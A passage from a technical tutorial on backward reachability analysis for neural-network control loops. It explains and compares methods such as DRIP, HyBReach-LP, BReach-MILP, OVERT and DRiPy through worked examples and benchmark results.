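Splitting only the target works less well, because the control limits can keep the backreachable set large however small the target is. In the one-dimensional example, the backreachable set would still be [−1, 1] even if the target were the single point 0. Cutting the target [−1, 1] at zero gives [−0.8, 0.8], whereas cutting R_box at zero gave [−0.67, 0.67].

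On the double integrator, Rober and colleagues averaged the error of the fifth backward set over five randomly placed targets. Splitting only the target gave the worst results. Splitting only the region did better, but by 144 cells its error had reached a floor. Combining a 4 by 4 split of the target with 9 cells per region brought the error close to zero. For the same computation time, the combined method had almost ten times less error than either method alone.

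The same researchers repeated the region-only test with rectangles rotated to fit the sets, and the error again stopped falling as they added cells. It also stopped falling when they used a fixed 2 by 2 split of the target, though at a lower level.

### Reusing the result as the next region

DRIP, short for Domain Refinement Iteration with Polytopes, shrinks the region without splitting it. *DRIP* starts from the observation that the backreachable set is often much larger than the set of interest. The algorithm runs CROWN over R_box only on the first pass. Each later pass runs CROWN over the previous pass's outer approximation to obtain a smaller one.

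In the one-dimensional example, the first pass gives [−6/7, 6/7]. Over this interval, the first ReLU's input is between 1/7 and 13/7, so it is always on, and the second's is between −13/7 and −1/7, so it is always off. The network therefore computes u = x on this interval, and CROWN's bounds are exact. The next state is 2x, so the second pass gives the true set, [−0.5, 0.5].

Further passes also remove the extra width that looser control limits add to the first result:

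| Region after | Limits [−1, 1] | Limits [−3, 3] |
|---|---|---|
| Control limits only | [−2, 2] | [−4, 4] |
| First pass | [−0.86, 0.86] | [−1.54, 1.54] |
| Second pass | [−0.5, 0.5] | [−0.70, 0.70] |
| Third pass | [−0.5, 0.5] | [−0.5, 0.5] |

With the wider limits, the second pass restores the one-step safety proof for the starting set [1.2, 1.5].

Each pass is sound because it removes only states that cannot lead to the target. Write the target T as the set of states with Hx ≤ h, and let D be a region that contains all of P(T). A pass works as follows:

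1. CROWN finds a matrix M and a vector m such that Mx + m ≤ H f(x) for every x in D.
2. The new region D′ consists of the states in D that satisfy Mx + m ≤ h.

Any state x in P(T) lies in D, and its next state is in the target, so H f(x) ≤ h. Therefore Mx + m ≤ h, so x is also in D′. The first region, R_box, contains P(T), so every later region does too.

The regions never grow, because each pass keeps the old constraints and adds new ones. A user can therefore stop after any pass and still have a valid outer approximation. *DRIP* suggests stopping either after a fixed number of passes or once the volume barely changes. Akinwande and colleagues combine both rules in DRiPy, their extension of the method to nonlinear plants.

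Repeated passes cannot remove every error, because DRIP keeps one convex region and the true set may consist of separate pieces. In the earlier example where the next state is |x| and the target is [1, 2], the true set is [−2, −1] ∪ [1, 2], but no number of passes can shrink the region below [−2, 2]. Splitting the region at zero gives both pieces exactly, because the input to the network's only ReLU does not change sign within either half. *DRIP* notes that users can combine refinement with splitting, and leaves the convergence of the passes for future work.

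### Polytopes instead of boxes

Each row of Hx ≤ h describes one facet, or flat side, of the target polytope. BReach-LP applies CROWN only to the network, while DRIP applies it to the whole closed loop f and computes a lower bound for each row of H f(x). Each bound gives one linear inequality on the earlier state. These inequalities and the old constraints together form the new polytope, so the refinement step constructs it without solving any LPs.

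This also determines which way the sides should face. When the double integrator's controller always outputs 0, the target's four facets become the constraints |s + v| ≤ 1 and |v| ≤ 1, which describe the true parallelogram exactly.

CROWN normally works over a box, so enclosing the polytope in a box before the next pass would lose some of this gain. DRIP avoids this by using the polytope's vertices. A linear function reaches its minimum over a polytope at a vertex, so evaluating the function at each vertex is enough to find the minimum. To do this within CROWN, DRIP adds a linear layer in front of the closed loop. Its inputs are non-negative weights that add up to 1, and its output is the corresponding weighted average of the vertices, which can be any point in the polytope.

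The parallelogram has vertices (−2, 1), (0, 1), (0, −1) and (2, −1). Suppose a network has a ReLU with input s + v + 1.5. This input is 0.5, 2.5, 0.5 and 2.5 at the four vertices, so the ReLU is on throughout the parallelogram and needs no relaxation. Over the surrounding box, the input ranges from −1.5 to 4.5, and CROWN would have to relax the ReLU.

Listing the vertices can take a lot of computation when there are many state variables. The paper therefore includes a variant, DRIP-HPoly, that keeps the polytope as its result but puts a box around it before running CROWN. This avoids the vertex calculation but gives looser bounds.

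### Experiments with DRIP

*DRIP* tests each of these changes over five backward steps of the double integrator, using the same small controller as Rober and colleagues. Adding the refinement loop to BReach-LP, with boxes and LPs unchanged, tightened the sets substantially within five passes, but further passes brought no improvement. With polytopes and five passes, the first three sets were nearly exact, but the last two were still somewhat loose. Running CROWN over the polytopes themselves made those last two sets much tighter.

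DRIP reduced the error in the final set by a factor of 371 compared with BReach-LP, with a similar runtime of about 0.3 seconds. The extra passes add little runtime because the polytope formulation replaces many of the LPs. The experiment used no splitting, and its baseline was BReach-LP as published in the 2022 conference paper, so it does not compare DRIP with guided partitioning or with splitting the target.

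The second experiment used a ground robot whose state is its position in the plane and whose control sets its velocity. A network with two hidden layers of ten neurons steered the robot around a square obstacle. The analysis split the target into four cells, compared with 16 in the earlier work, and ran 15 passes for each. It then took the convex hull of the four results, which is the smallest convex set that contains them all.

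After 15 passes, this hull lay inside the obstacle. By the same argument as for the quadrotor, a robot that starts outside the obstacle, anywhere in the state space under study, can never enter it. This is stronger than safety over a fixed number of steps and required only one backward step. The paper also shows 400 simulated trajectories, but the proof does not depend on them.

The main drawback of DRIP's polytopes is their growing number of facets. Each pass can add one facet for every facet of the target. In the double integrator test, the region starts as a box with four sides. If the target is also a box, five passes can produce a polytope with up to 4 + 5 × 4 = 24 facets. This polytope is the target for the second backward step, which can produce one with up to 4 + 5 × 24 = 124 facets. After five backward steps, the polytope can have up to 15,624 facets.

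These are worst-case figures. A user can stop the growth by bounding the set with a box after each step or pass, which takes a few LPs, but this was not necessary in the experiments in *DRIP*.

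## Going back several steps

A one-step set can reveal only collisions at the next step. In a test from their 2022 conference paper, Rober and colleagues deliberately trained a faulty controller that steered a ground robot towards the obstacle from states along one diagonal line. The robot took six steps to reach it. The fifth and sixth backward sets overlapped the starting set, so the analysis correctly gave no safety proof, whereas a one-step analysis would have missed the danger.

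Let x[k] and u[k] be the state and control k steps before reaching the target, so x[0] is the state on arrival. Let E₀ be the target T, and let Eₖ, usually a box, be the computed outer approximation of Pₖ. Let Rₖ be the box around the states from which some permitted control leads into Eₖ₋₁.

### A new box after every step

The simplest way to go further back is to repeat the one-step method with the last result as the new target. This is concrete analysis, and BReach-LP works this way. At step k, its LPs minimise and maximise each state variable subject to

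- A x[k] + B u[k] + c is in Eₖ₋₁,
- Φₖ x[k] + βₖ ≤ u[k] ≤ Ψₖ x[k] + αₖ,
- x[k] is in Rₖ.

The result is a valid outer approximation because Eₖ₋₁ contains Pₖ₋₁, so every state that leads into Pₖ₋₁ also leads into Eₖ₋₁. The LPs stay the same size however far back the analysis goes.

However, Eₖ₋₁ usually contains some harmless states too. The next step treats them as part of the target, adds the states that lead to them, and puts a new box around everything. The error therefore compounds, which numerical analysts call the wrapping effect.

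The bounding boxes can grow quickly even when the relaxation is exact. Suppose the plant rotates the state by 45° about the origin at every step and the controller always outputs 0, which makes the relaxation exact. Let the target be the square in which both state variables lie between −1 and 1. The states that enter the target in one step form the same square rotated by 45°. Its corners are √2 from the origin, so the box around it is √2 times as wide as the target.

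Concrete analysis then turns this box and encloses it in another box twice as wide as the target. But two turns of 45° make a right angle, so the true set P₂ is the target square. After eight steps, the true set is again the target square, while the concrete box is 16 times as wide and has 256 times the area.

The problem here comes from using a box, not from working one step at a time. DRIP also uses each result as the next target, but its polytopes can have slanted sides, so it would represent the rotated square exactly.

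### Keeping the constraints of every step

Symbolic analysis avoids the intermediate boxes' errors by looking for a whole path to the target. The unknowns are now all the states and controls from x[k], u[k] down to x[1], u[1]. For every j from k down to 1, they must satisfy

- x[j−1] = A x[j] + B u[j] + c,
- x[j−1] is in Eⱼ₋₁,
- Φⱼ x[j] + βⱼ ≤ u[j] ≤ Ψⱼ x[j] + αⱼ,
- x[j] is in Rⱼ.

The last constraint matters only for j = k, since the later states already have to lie in the smaller boxes. The LPs again minimise and maximise each variable of x[k], and the results define Eₖ.

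In the turning example, x[1] must lie in the first box, and the path must now also continue from x[1] into the target square. This excludes the corners that the box added, so the second set is exactly the target square. Symbolic analysis still returns a box at each step, but the error of one box does not carry over to the next.

The proof that Eₖ contains Pₖ starts from any state in Pₖ and follows the path along which the network steers it to the target. The state j steps before arrival lies in Pⱼ, and for j < k the earlier calculations have shown that Eⱼ contains Pⱼ. The bounds on the network hold over these boxes, and over Rₖ at step k, so the path satisfies every constraint. Its first state must therefore lie between the minima and maxima that define Eₖ.

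A symbolic LP is larger than a concrete one because it keeps the constraints of all steps. For the double integrator, which has two state variables and one control, a concrete LP has 3 unknowns at every step, whereas a symbolic LP for the fifth step has 15. Rober and colleagues consider LPs fast enough for this when the plant is linear.

### Boxing only now and then

For nonlinear plants, the optimisation problem is usually a MILP, and the computation required can grow much faster. An exact encoding uses one on/off variable per ReLU at each step, so five steps with a ten-ReLU controller already require 50, plus any for the plant.

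Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues had met the same problem in forward analysis in *OVERT* (2021) and combined the two approaches. Their hybrid-symbolic method might compute nine quick one-step sets, then solve an optimisation problem spanning several steps to get a tight set for step ten, and start again from that set. The quick sets supply the regions over which the method bounds the plant's nonlinear functions.

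In the turning example, calculating symbolically over three steps at a time would make the box grow by a factor of √2 every third step instead of every step. After 24 steps, the box would be 16 times as wide as the true set, compared with 4,096 times under concrete analysis. Rober and colleagues use a similar scheme for nonlinear plants, with a symbolic calculation after every third concrete step.

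If the starting set is fixed and we only need to know whether the loop is safe, the final box is unnecessary as well. Sidrane and colleagues also ask directly whether any path satisfies the constraints of every step, begins in the starting set and ends in the unsafe region. This typically takes less computation than finding a set, because the solver has nothing to minimise or maximise, and it avoids the error introduced by the final box. But the answer applies only to that starting set, whereas a backward set can be compared with any number of them.

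### ReBReach-LP and HyBReach-LP

ReBReach-LP, from the 2022 conference paper by Rober and colleagues, adds a second pass to BReach-LP. The first pass runs BReach-LP over the whole horizon and stores every box Eₖ, along with CROWN's bounds on the network over that box. The second pass goes back through the steps, starting with the second, and makes two changes:

1. It runs CROWN over Eₖ, or over cells of Eₖ, instead of the larger region Rₖ.
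2. It solves the symbolic LPs, with the stored boxes and bounds for the steps closer to the target.

The first-step set does not change. For N steps and n state variables, the number of LPs per cell rises from 2nN to 2n(2N − 1), not counting those for the backreachable sets. For five steps of the double integrator, it rises from 20 to 36.

HyBReach-LP, from the later journal article, includes the symbolic constraints in the first pass. At each step, it runs CROWN over Rₖ or its cells, solves the symbolic LPs and puts a box around the results. It then runs CROWN again over this box and stores the bounds for the LPs of the following steps. It solves the same number of LPs as BReach-LP. Unlike in ReBReach-LP, the bounds for the step being calculated still have to hold over the larger region Rₖ.

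Later methods also use a loose pass to prepare a tighter one. Akinwande and colleagues' hybrid strategy in the FABRIC paper first computes concrete backward sets, then uses them as the regions for a symbolic calculation. Their *Closing the Loop* does this in forward analysis, where a single concrete pass sets the regions for the whole horizon.

### Two steps by hand

In the one-dimensional example, the exact sets are P₁ = [−0.5, 0.5] and P₂ = [−0.25, 0.25]. Without splitting, the first computed set is E₁ = [−6/7, 6/7].

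BReach-LP takes E₁ as the target for the second step. Controls between −1 and 1 can reach it from R₂ = [−13/7, 13/7], so CROWN bounds the network over that interval:

| | ReLU(x + 1) | ReLU(x − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Range of its input | −6/7 to 20/7 | −20/7 to 6/7 |
| Upper line | (10/13)x + 10/7 | (3/13)x + 3/7 |
| Lower line | x + 1 | 0 |

Together these give

(10/13)x − 3/7 ≤ π(x) ≤ (10/13)x + 3/7.

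The largest state that can reach E₁ uses the smallest control, so

x + (10/13)x − 3/7 ≤ 6/7,

(23/13)x ≤ 9/7,

x ≤ 117/161 ≈ 0.727.

By symmetry, the concrete result is about [−0.727, 0.727].

HyBReach-LP has the same bounds at the second step, but it has also run CROWN again over E₁. As in DRIP's second pass, the bounds over this interval are exact, so u[1] = x[1]. The path must end in the target, so 2x[1] ≤ 1 and x[1] ≤ 1/2. The second-step constraint becomes

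(23/13)x[2] − 3/7 ≤ 1/2,

(23/13)x[2] ≤ 13/14,

x[2] ≤ 169/322 ≈ 0.525.

The improvement comes entirely from bounding the network again. With the original bounds, 0.75x ± 0.5, the extra constraint would be 1.75x[1] − 0.5 ≤ 1, which is equivalent to the existing bound x[1] ≤ 6/7. An interval has no corners to cut off, so in one dimension, symbolic constraints without new bounds would give 0.727 again.

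ReBReach-LP then runs CROWN over the concrete result, [−0.727, 0.727]. The bounds are exact at both steps, so x[1] = 2x[2] and 2x[1] ≤ 1, which gives x[2] ≤ 1/4.

| Method | Second-step set | Width relative to the exact set |
|---|---|---|
| Control limits alone | [−3, 3] | 12 |
| BReach-LP | [−0.727, 0.727] | 2.9 |
| HyBReach-LP | [−0.525, 0.525] | 2.1 |
| ReBReach-LP | [−0.25, 0.25] | 1 |
| DRIP, two passes per step | [−0.25, 0.25] | 1 |

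ReBReach-LP finds the exact second set but leaves the first at [−0.857, 0.857]. DRIP finds both exactly because it repeats its refinement at every step.

### The double-integrator test

Rober and colleagues compared the three LP methods on the double integrator, with the same small controller as in their splitting tests. They again measured error as the excess area of the computed box divided by the area of the tightest box around the true set. A box with zero error can therefore still include states outside the true set. The tightest box is estimated from simulations, which can miss states near its edge, so the true errors may be slightly smaller than the reported ones.

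| Algorithm | Error in the final set | Original runtime | Runtime after speed-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| BReach-LP | 24.5 | 1.540 s | 0.855 s |
| HyBReach-LP | 4.68 | 2.243 s | 0.838 s |
| ReBReach-LP | 2.97 | 3.410 s | 1.425 s |

Parametric programming and LP skipping remove HyBReach-LP's extra runtime over BReach-LP, leaving a difference smaller than the variation between runs. ReBReach-LP takes 70% longer than HyBReach-LP and has about a third less error. Rober and colleagues choose HyBReach-LP as the standard method, which makes sense when the time saved can be used for finer splitting.

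An error of 4.68 is still large, because it means the box has 5.68 times the area of the tightest box. For BReach-LP, the box has 25.5 times that area. The 371-fold improvement reported for DRIP can't be compared with the figures in this table, because *DRIP* divides by the area of the true set instead of the area of the tightest box around it.

### Paths that exist only in the boxes

Even very fine splitting left some error on the double integrator, because the symbolic constraints only require a path to pass through the boxes E₁, E₂ and so on, rather than the true sets inside them.

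The earlier example in which the next state is |x| shows how a false path survives. The plant is x + u, the network outputs 2·ReLU(−x), and the target is [1, 2]. Fine splitting finds the two pieces of the first set, [−2, −1] and [1, 2]. HyBReach-LP then replaces them by a single interval, [−2, 2], and CROWN's bounds over this interval are

−2x ≤ u ≤ 2 − x.

At x = 0.5, the network outputs 0 and the loop stays at 0.5 forever. But the bounds allow any control from −1 to 1.5, including 0.5, which would move the state to 1, inside the target. The path 0.5, 0.5, 1 therefore satisfies the constraints of the LPs for the second step.

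Smaller cells at the second step do not remove the path, because it still uses the loose bounds over [−2, 2] at x[1] = 0.5. Keeping the two pieces of the first set separate would remove it, but each piece would then need its own calculation at the next step.

Rober and colleagues plot two such paths for the double integrator. Both begin in the fifth box and reach the target under the relaxed constraints without staying in the true sets. They suggest using shapes that fit the true sets better than boxes do. But rotated boxes also left some error, which they attribute to the combination of imperfect shapes and loose network bounds. If each Eⱼ equalled Pⱼ, these paths would be ruled out because no path could leave the true sets. Exact network bounds would also rule them out, since every path would then be a real one.

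### When one step covers every horizon

In some cases there is no need to go back several steps. If the first outer approximation E₁ lies inside the target T, then every earlier set Pₖ lies inside T as well. The proof is by induction:

1. P₁ lies inside E₁, and E₁ lies inside T, so P₁ lies inside T.
2. Suppose that Pₖ lies inside T. Every state that leads into Pₖ then also leads into T, so Pₖ₊₁ = P(Pₖ) lies inside P(T), which is P₁.
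3. By the first point, Pₖ₊₁ therefore lies inside T too.

A loop that starts outside the target then cannot enter it as long as the loop stays in the operating region. The quadrotor and ground-robot proofs described earlier relied on this rule. An empty E₁ is a special case, since the empty set lies inside any target.

In the one-dimensional example, the rule also proves that no state starting outside the obstacle [−1, 1] ever enters it, including those starting in [1.2, 1.5], because E₁ = [−6/7, 6/7] lies inside the obstacle. The proof holds even though the state grows without limit from [1.2, 1.5], because the operating region can be the whole line. The control limits alone keep R₁ bounded for this plant.

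Whether the rule applies can depend on how tight the bounds are. With the wider control limits [−3, 3], the first DRIP pass gives [−1.54, 1.54], which extends beyond the obstacle, so the rule does not apply. A second pass shrinks the interval to [−0.70, 0.70], so one backward step again covers every horizon.

Rober and colleagues state the rule for the computed boxes but prove it only for the true sets. A later box could in principle extend beyond the target, because CROWN may use a different lower line for a ReLU over a smaller region. This does not matter to an analyst who stops after the first step, because safety depends only on the true sets.

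The same argument works if the analysis takes several steps to return to the target. Suppose Eₘ is the first computed set inside T. Then Pₘ lies inside T, and going back another i steps from both sets shows that Pₘ₊ᵢ lies inside Pᵢ. Therefore, the target and the boxes E₁ to Eₘ₋₁ together contain Pₖ for every horizon k.

In the turning example, symbolic analysis reaches this point at the second step, because E₂ is the target square itself. A loop that starts outside both T and E₁ therefore stays safe forever. Concrete analysis never reaches it, because its boxes keep growing.

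Rober and colleagues prove a more general version, in which a later outer approximation lies inside any earlier true set. The earlier set can also be an outer approximation if all the sets come from concrete analysis, because each set then contains every state that leads into the previous one. Symbolic sets lack this property, so one symbolic box lying inside another does not by itself justify stopping.

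## Nonlinear plants

The LPs described so far work only for linear plants, but many vehicles have nonlinear dynamics. For example, a ground robot driving at speed v in direction θ has velocity v cos θ along one axis and v sin θ along the other, both of which are nonlinear in θ. Giving these exact formulas to a general nonlinear solver would be risky because the solver may stop at a local optimum. The box around the dangerous states could then be too small without the analyst knowing.

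Rober and colleagues instead enclose the plant's dynamics between piecewise-linear bounds. A MILP solver can find global optima under these bounds, and every trajectory of the real plant satisfies them. The bounds come from OVERT, an algorithm Sidrane and colleagues built for forward analysis.

### One variable at a time

OVERT breaks the formula for each state variable into small steps, each of which is either linear or a function of one variable. Sidrane and colleagues illustrate this with sin(x² + y − log z), where x, y and z all lie between 1 and 2:

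| Step | Range | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| a = x² | 1 to 4 | upper and lower bounds |
| b = log z | 0 to 0.69 | upper and lower bounds |
| c = a + y − b | 1.31 to 6 | exact |
| result = sin c | −1 to 1 | upper and lower bounds |

Each bound holds only over a stated interval, so the ranges of the earlier steps determine where the later ones need bounds.

A product such as v cos θ has two factors and does not fit this scheme directly. OVERT rewrites it with the identity

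x·y = exp(log x + log y).

The logarithm is defined only for positive inputs, so OVERT first shifts and rescales each factor to lie between a small positive number ξ and 1 + ξ. A single product requires two logarithms and an exponential, each with its own bounds.

### Secants and tangents

Where a function is convex, a secant (a straight line joining two points of the graph) lies above the graph between those points, and every tangent lies below it. Where the function is concave, the secant lies below the graph and the tangents lie above it. OVERT splits the interval wherever the curvature changes sign and bounds each piece separately. In the example above, sin c is concave for c below π and convex from π to 6.

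The secant of x² over [0, 2] is the line 2x, which lies 1 above the graph at x = 1. Two secants that meet at x = 1 reduce the maximum gap to 1/4, and four secants over equal pieces reduce it to 1/16. A secant over a piece of width h has a maximum gap of h²/4, at its midpoint, so doubling the number of equal pieces divides the maximum gap by four.

OVERT places the breakpoints so that the area between the bound and the function is as small as possible. For secants, Sidrane and colleagues derive the condition

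f′(xᵢ) = (f(xᵢ₊₁) − f(xᵢ₋₁)) / (xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ₋₁).

The slope of the function at each breakpoint must equal the slope of the line joining its two neighbours. For x² this becomes 2xᵢ = xᵢ₊₁ + xᵢ₋₁, so the best breakpoints are equally spaced. For most other functions, a numerical solver has to find them. Poorly placed breakpoints make the bound looser but still valid, since any secant of a convex function is an upper bound.

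The lower bound for x² consists of tangents. OVERT makes the outermost ones touch the graph at the ends of the interval, so the bounds of neighbouring stretches join up. This takes one more piece for the same accuracy. Tangents at 0, 1 and 2 leave a gap of 1/4, and five equally spaced tangents leave 1/16. OVERT also moves both bounds away from the graph by a small margin to guard against rounding errors.

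More pieces give tighter bounds but need more binary variables in the MILP. Sidrane and colleagues used enough pieces in their experiments to keep the relative error below 2%. They found that solving times depended much more on the network's binary variables than on the plant's.

### A ReLU as integer constraints

Suppose the input z of a ReLU lies between l and r, with l < 0 < r, and call its output h. With an extra variable b that must be 0 or 1, the constraints are

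- h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z,
- h ≤ r b,
- h ≤ z − l (1 − b).

If b = 0, the second line makes h = 0, and h ≥ z then implies z ≤ 0. If b = 1, the last line becomes h ≤ z, so h = z, and h ≥ 0 then implies z ≥ 0. Together, the two cases reproduce the ReLU exactly. A ReLU whose input cannot change sign needs no b. OVERT's bounds can use a similar encoding because they consist of maximums and minimums of linear functions.

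To avoid checking every on/off combination, the solver first lets every b take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into an LP. For each ReLU, the constraints describe a triangle whose top edge is the line r(z − l)/(r − l), the same upper line that CROWN uses. This triangle contains the ReLU's graph, so the LP's maximum is at least as large as the true maximum. If some b is fractional in the LP's solution, the solver splits the problem into one case with b = 0 and another with b = 1, and repeats the process on each. It discards any case whose LP maximum is no larger than the value of a solution it has already found.

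A solver that runs out of time still gives a proven upper limit on the maximum. A box built from such limits is a valid outer approximation, though it may be much too large. Using the best solution found so far would be unsafe, because the true maximum might be larger. Sidrane and colleagues use the proven limits even when the solver finishes, since this also protects against small numerical errors.

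### BReach-MILP

Rober and colleagues combine these encodings in BReach-MILP. In BReach-LP, the plant is exact and CROWN relaxes the network. BReach-MILP reverses this, with an exact network and a relaxed plant. It takes one step back as follows:

1. Bound the plant with OVERT over the whole operating region and all permitted controls.
2. Ignore the network. Minimise and maximise each state variable over the states from which some permitted control can lead to the target under these bounds. The results define R_box.
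3. Run OVERT again over R_box, where the intervals are shorter and the bounds tighter.
4. Encode the network exactly over R_box.
5. Minimise and maximise each state variable again, now with the encoded network supplying the control. The results define P_box.

For the next step back, P_box becomes the target and the algorithm returns to stage 2. With n state variables, the algorithm solves 4n MILPs per step, the same number as the LPs BReach-LP solves without splitting.

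Because its encoding is exact, BReach-MILP works only with piecewise-linear activation functions such as ReLU and leaky ReLU, not with tanh or sigmoid, which CROWN can handle.

A small example shows how the stages fit together. Keep the network from the one-dimensional example, whose output is x clipped to [−1, 1], but change the plant to

x(t+1) = x(t)² + u(t).

Let the operating region be [0, 2], and let the target and the control limits both be [−1, 1]. The next state is x² + x for x up to 1 and x² + 1 for x above 1. This state lies in the target when x² + x ≤ 1, so the exact backprojection set is [0, 0.618].

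Using three tangents at a time, BReach-MILP proceeds like this:

1. Over [0, 2], the lower bound on x² is the largest of 0, 2x − 1 and 4x − 4.
2. The control −1 brings the state into the target if this lower bound is at most 2, so R_box = [0, 1.5].
3. Over [0, 1.5], the tangents touch the graph at 0, 0.75 and 1.5. The middle one is 1.5x − 0.5625.
4. The first ReLU is always on in this region. The second needs a variable b, with u = x when b = 0 and u = 1 when b = 1.
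5. If b = 0, the target requires 1.5x − 0.5625 + x ≤ 1, so x ≤ 0.625. If b = 1, then x ≥ 1 and the next state is at least 1.9375, which misses the target.

The outer approximation is [0, 0.625], about 1% wider than the exact set. Without the second run of OVERT, the bound 2x − 1 would have given [0, 0.667], which is 8% too wide.

All of the error in this example comes from the relaxed plant. With two or more state variables, the box shape also adds error, as it does for linear plants, and repeated concrete steps compound it.

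### A robot whose headings wrap around

Rober and colleagues tested BReach-MILP on the ground robot described at the start of this section. The state is the robot's position, and a network with three hidden layers of ten ReLUs outputs the speed v and the heading θ. They trained the network on about a million examples to imitate a field of directions leading around a square obstacle at the origin. The robot starts to the left of the obstacle.

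They computed nine backprojection sets with concrete analysis. None overlapped the starting set, so the loop is safe for nine steps.

In the linear version of the task, all the sets stayed close to the obstacle, but in the nonlinear version they extended further and further to the right. This suggested that the robot would go back into the obstacle from some positions on the far side, although the training data directed it away from the obstacle there. Rober and colleagues sampled points from the first set, simulated one step from each, and found that some did lead to a collision, a behavior they had not designed.

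The cause was the representation of the heading as an angle from 0 to 2π, where both ends of the range mean "to the right". Just above the horizontal axis, the robot should head right and slightly up, at an angle near 0. Just below the axis, it should head right and slightly down, at an angle near 2π. These directions are almost the same, but the numbers are far apart. A ReLU network is continuous, so between the two positions its output must pass through every value in between, including π, which sends the robot left, into the obstacle.

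The fault does not affect the chosen starting set, because a heading of π points away from the obstacle when the robot is to its left. This was partly luck. Rober and colleagues note that if angles had ranged from −π to π, the dangerous positions would have been on the left, and the backprojection sets would have spread into the starting set. Near the obstacle on that side, the desired heading would jump from nearly π to nearly −π, and the network's heading would pass through 0, which points at the obstacle.

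Random simulation across the operating region could easily miss such a narrow band of positions. The researchers found it through the backprojection sets, even though the safety proof had succeeded. The band also prevents a stronger proof. The first backprojection set extends outside the obstacle, so the rule that lets one backward step cover every horizon does not apply.

### Enclosing products directly

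OVERT handles products with long chains of constraints, which require heavy computation when a plant contains many products. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues, 2025) replaces the chain with a pair of surfaces, one below the function and one above it.

For a function of two variables, the method lays a grid over the rectangle of possible inputs and stores a lower and an upper value at each grid point. It then divides each grid cell into two triangles and interpolates both values linearly over each triangle. The polyhedral enclosure is the region between the resulting surfaces. With more variables, the method uses simplices, the higher-dimensional equivalent of triangles.

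The method takes OVERT's bounds on the one-variable parts and combines them at the grid points. For a sum, it adds the two lower bounds and the two upper bounds. For a product, the basic version takes the smallest and largest values of each factor in a cell, multiplies them in every combination, and keeps the smallest and largest results. Where several cells meet at a grid point, it uses the loosest of their bounds.

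This rule for products is sound but crude. Take v cos θ with v between 1 and 2 and cos θ between 0.5 and 1. With a single cell, the product lies between 0.5 and 2 everywhere. Akinwande and colleagues therefore also use the McCormick inequalities, which follow from multiplying out expressions that cannot be negative. Writing c for cos θ, we know that (v − 1)(c − 0.5) ≥ 0, and this rearranges to

v c ≥ 0.5v + c − 0.5.

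Three similar inequalities complete the set. At v = 1.5 and c = 0.75, where the true product is 1.125, the inequalities together give a range of 1 to 1.25, a sixth as wide as the range from the basic rule. In a five-step forward test on a car model, the McCormick inequalities reduced the volume of the final set by 56% and raised the runtime from 20 to 24 seconds.

To put an enclosure into a MILP, the method gives each grid point a non-negative weight, and the weights must add up to 1. The input is the weighted average of the grid points, and the output must lie between the weighted averages of the lower and upper values. Each triangle has an on/off variable. At most one triangle may be on, and only its corners can have positive weights. A grid of 16 cells has 32 triangles and so needs 32 on/off variables, but numbering the triangles in binary reduces this to five.

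Leaving out parts of the plant that a calculation does not need also reduces the solver's runtime. In a cruise-control benchmark with six state variables, each variable's update depends on only two or three of the others, and including only the relevant parts cut the runtime from 186 to 12 seconds. Tighter input ranges for the ReLUs also help. On a controller with three hidden layers, using CROWN to compute these ranges reduced the number of ReLUs that needed an on/off variable from 126 to 53, though the runtime fell by only 13%.

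Akinwande and colleagues compared their forward tool, OvertPoly, with OVERTVerify, which uses the original OVERT constraints. On a 50-step car benchmark, OvertPoly took 3,941 seconds instead of 16,348, but its final set had about 60% more volume. On a six-dimensional aircraft model, OVERTVerify took more than three hours with only three steps in one symbolic problem, while OvertPoly took less than three hours with 20. However, OVERTVerify's sets at 20 steps were several orders of magnitude smaller. Polyhedral enclosures can therefore give an answer within a practical time limit, with some loss of precision. Hybrid zonotopes, which can represent non-convex sets, are another way to enclose nonlinear plants.

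### Domain refinement without control limits

DRiPy, from the FABRIC paper by Akinwande and colleagues, uses polyhedral enclosures for backward analysis. It extends DRIP's idea of repeatedly shrinking the region under study to nonlinear plants. Each pass has three stages:

1. Encode the network, and enclose the plant, over the current region.
2. Minimise and maximise each state variable, requiring the next state to lie in the target.
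3. Make the resulting box the new region.

The first region is the whole operating region. As with DRIP, the result is valid after any pass. The constraints can include a disturbance, and the box then contains every state that may reach the target.

BReach-MILP needs control limits to compute R_box. Loose limits make R_box large, and the errors that follow are large too. DRiPy skips this stage because the encoded network already determines the control at every state, but it still needs a bounded operating region to start from.

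In the example with the plant x² + u, DRiPy starts from [0, 2] and uses three tangents per pass. The first pass gives [0, 0.667], the second [0, 0.6190] and the third [0, 0.61803], which agrees with the exact set to five decimal places. All of the improvement comes from using the same number of tangents over a shorter interval.

DRiPy uses boxes and must solve two MILPs per state variable in each pass, whereas DRIP constructs its polytopes without a solver. DRiPy can analyze several steps backward, using either concrete or symbolic analysis.

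### Tests on three plants

Akinwande and colleagues tested DRiPy over five symbolic backward steps on three standard benchmarks:

- TORA is a cart on a spring with a rotating weight inside. It has four state variables, and its only nonlinear term is a small sine.
- Unicycle is a car described by its position, heading and speed. It contains the products v cos θ and v sin θ.
- Attitude is a rotating aircraft with three variables for orientation and three for rotation rates. Its equations contain many products of these variables.

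They trained three sizes of ReLU controller for each plant. The baseline was HyBReach-MILP, a multi-step version of the approach by Rober and colleagues. The results for the smallest controllers were:

| Plant | HyBReach-MILP | DRiPy, no refinement | DRiPy with refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORA: time | 1.1 s | 1.6 s | 5.2 s |
| TORA: volume | 0.144 | 0.167 | 0.042 |
| Unicycle: time | 5,501 s | 61 s | 1,898 s |
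| Unicycle: volume | 1,840 | 151 | 40 |
| Attitude: time | 1,872 s | 78 s | 1,166 s |
| Attitude: volume | 373,000 | 25,700 | 125 |

On TORA, the baseline was faster than DRiPy without refinement and gave a smaller set. Akinwande and colleagues had expected the smaller set, since the baseline represents the nonlinear terms more precisely. On the two harder plants, Unicycle and Attitude, DRiPy without refinement was 24 to 90 times faster than the baseline and its sets were 12 to 15 times smaller. With refinement, its sets were 46 times smaller than the baseline's on Unicycle and over 2,900 times smaller on Attitude, and DRiPy was still faster.

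Larger controllers did not consistently take longer to analyze. On Unicycle, the refined analysis took 1,898 seconds with 250 neurons, 125 seconds with 500 and 1,611 seconds with 1,000. The analysis of the 500-neuron controller was faster because DRiPy needed far fewer passes. All three refined sets had a volume between 40 and 42.

The large ratios partly reflect the solver's time limit. Each call was limited to 900 seconds, and the baseline, HyBReach-MILP, often reached that limit, so its boxes came from the bounds the solver had proved by then. With more time, its sets would probably have been smaller and its runtimes even longer. The comparison shows which method does more within a fixed time budget, which is often what an engineer needs to know, but it doesn't show how tight the baseline's constraints could be.

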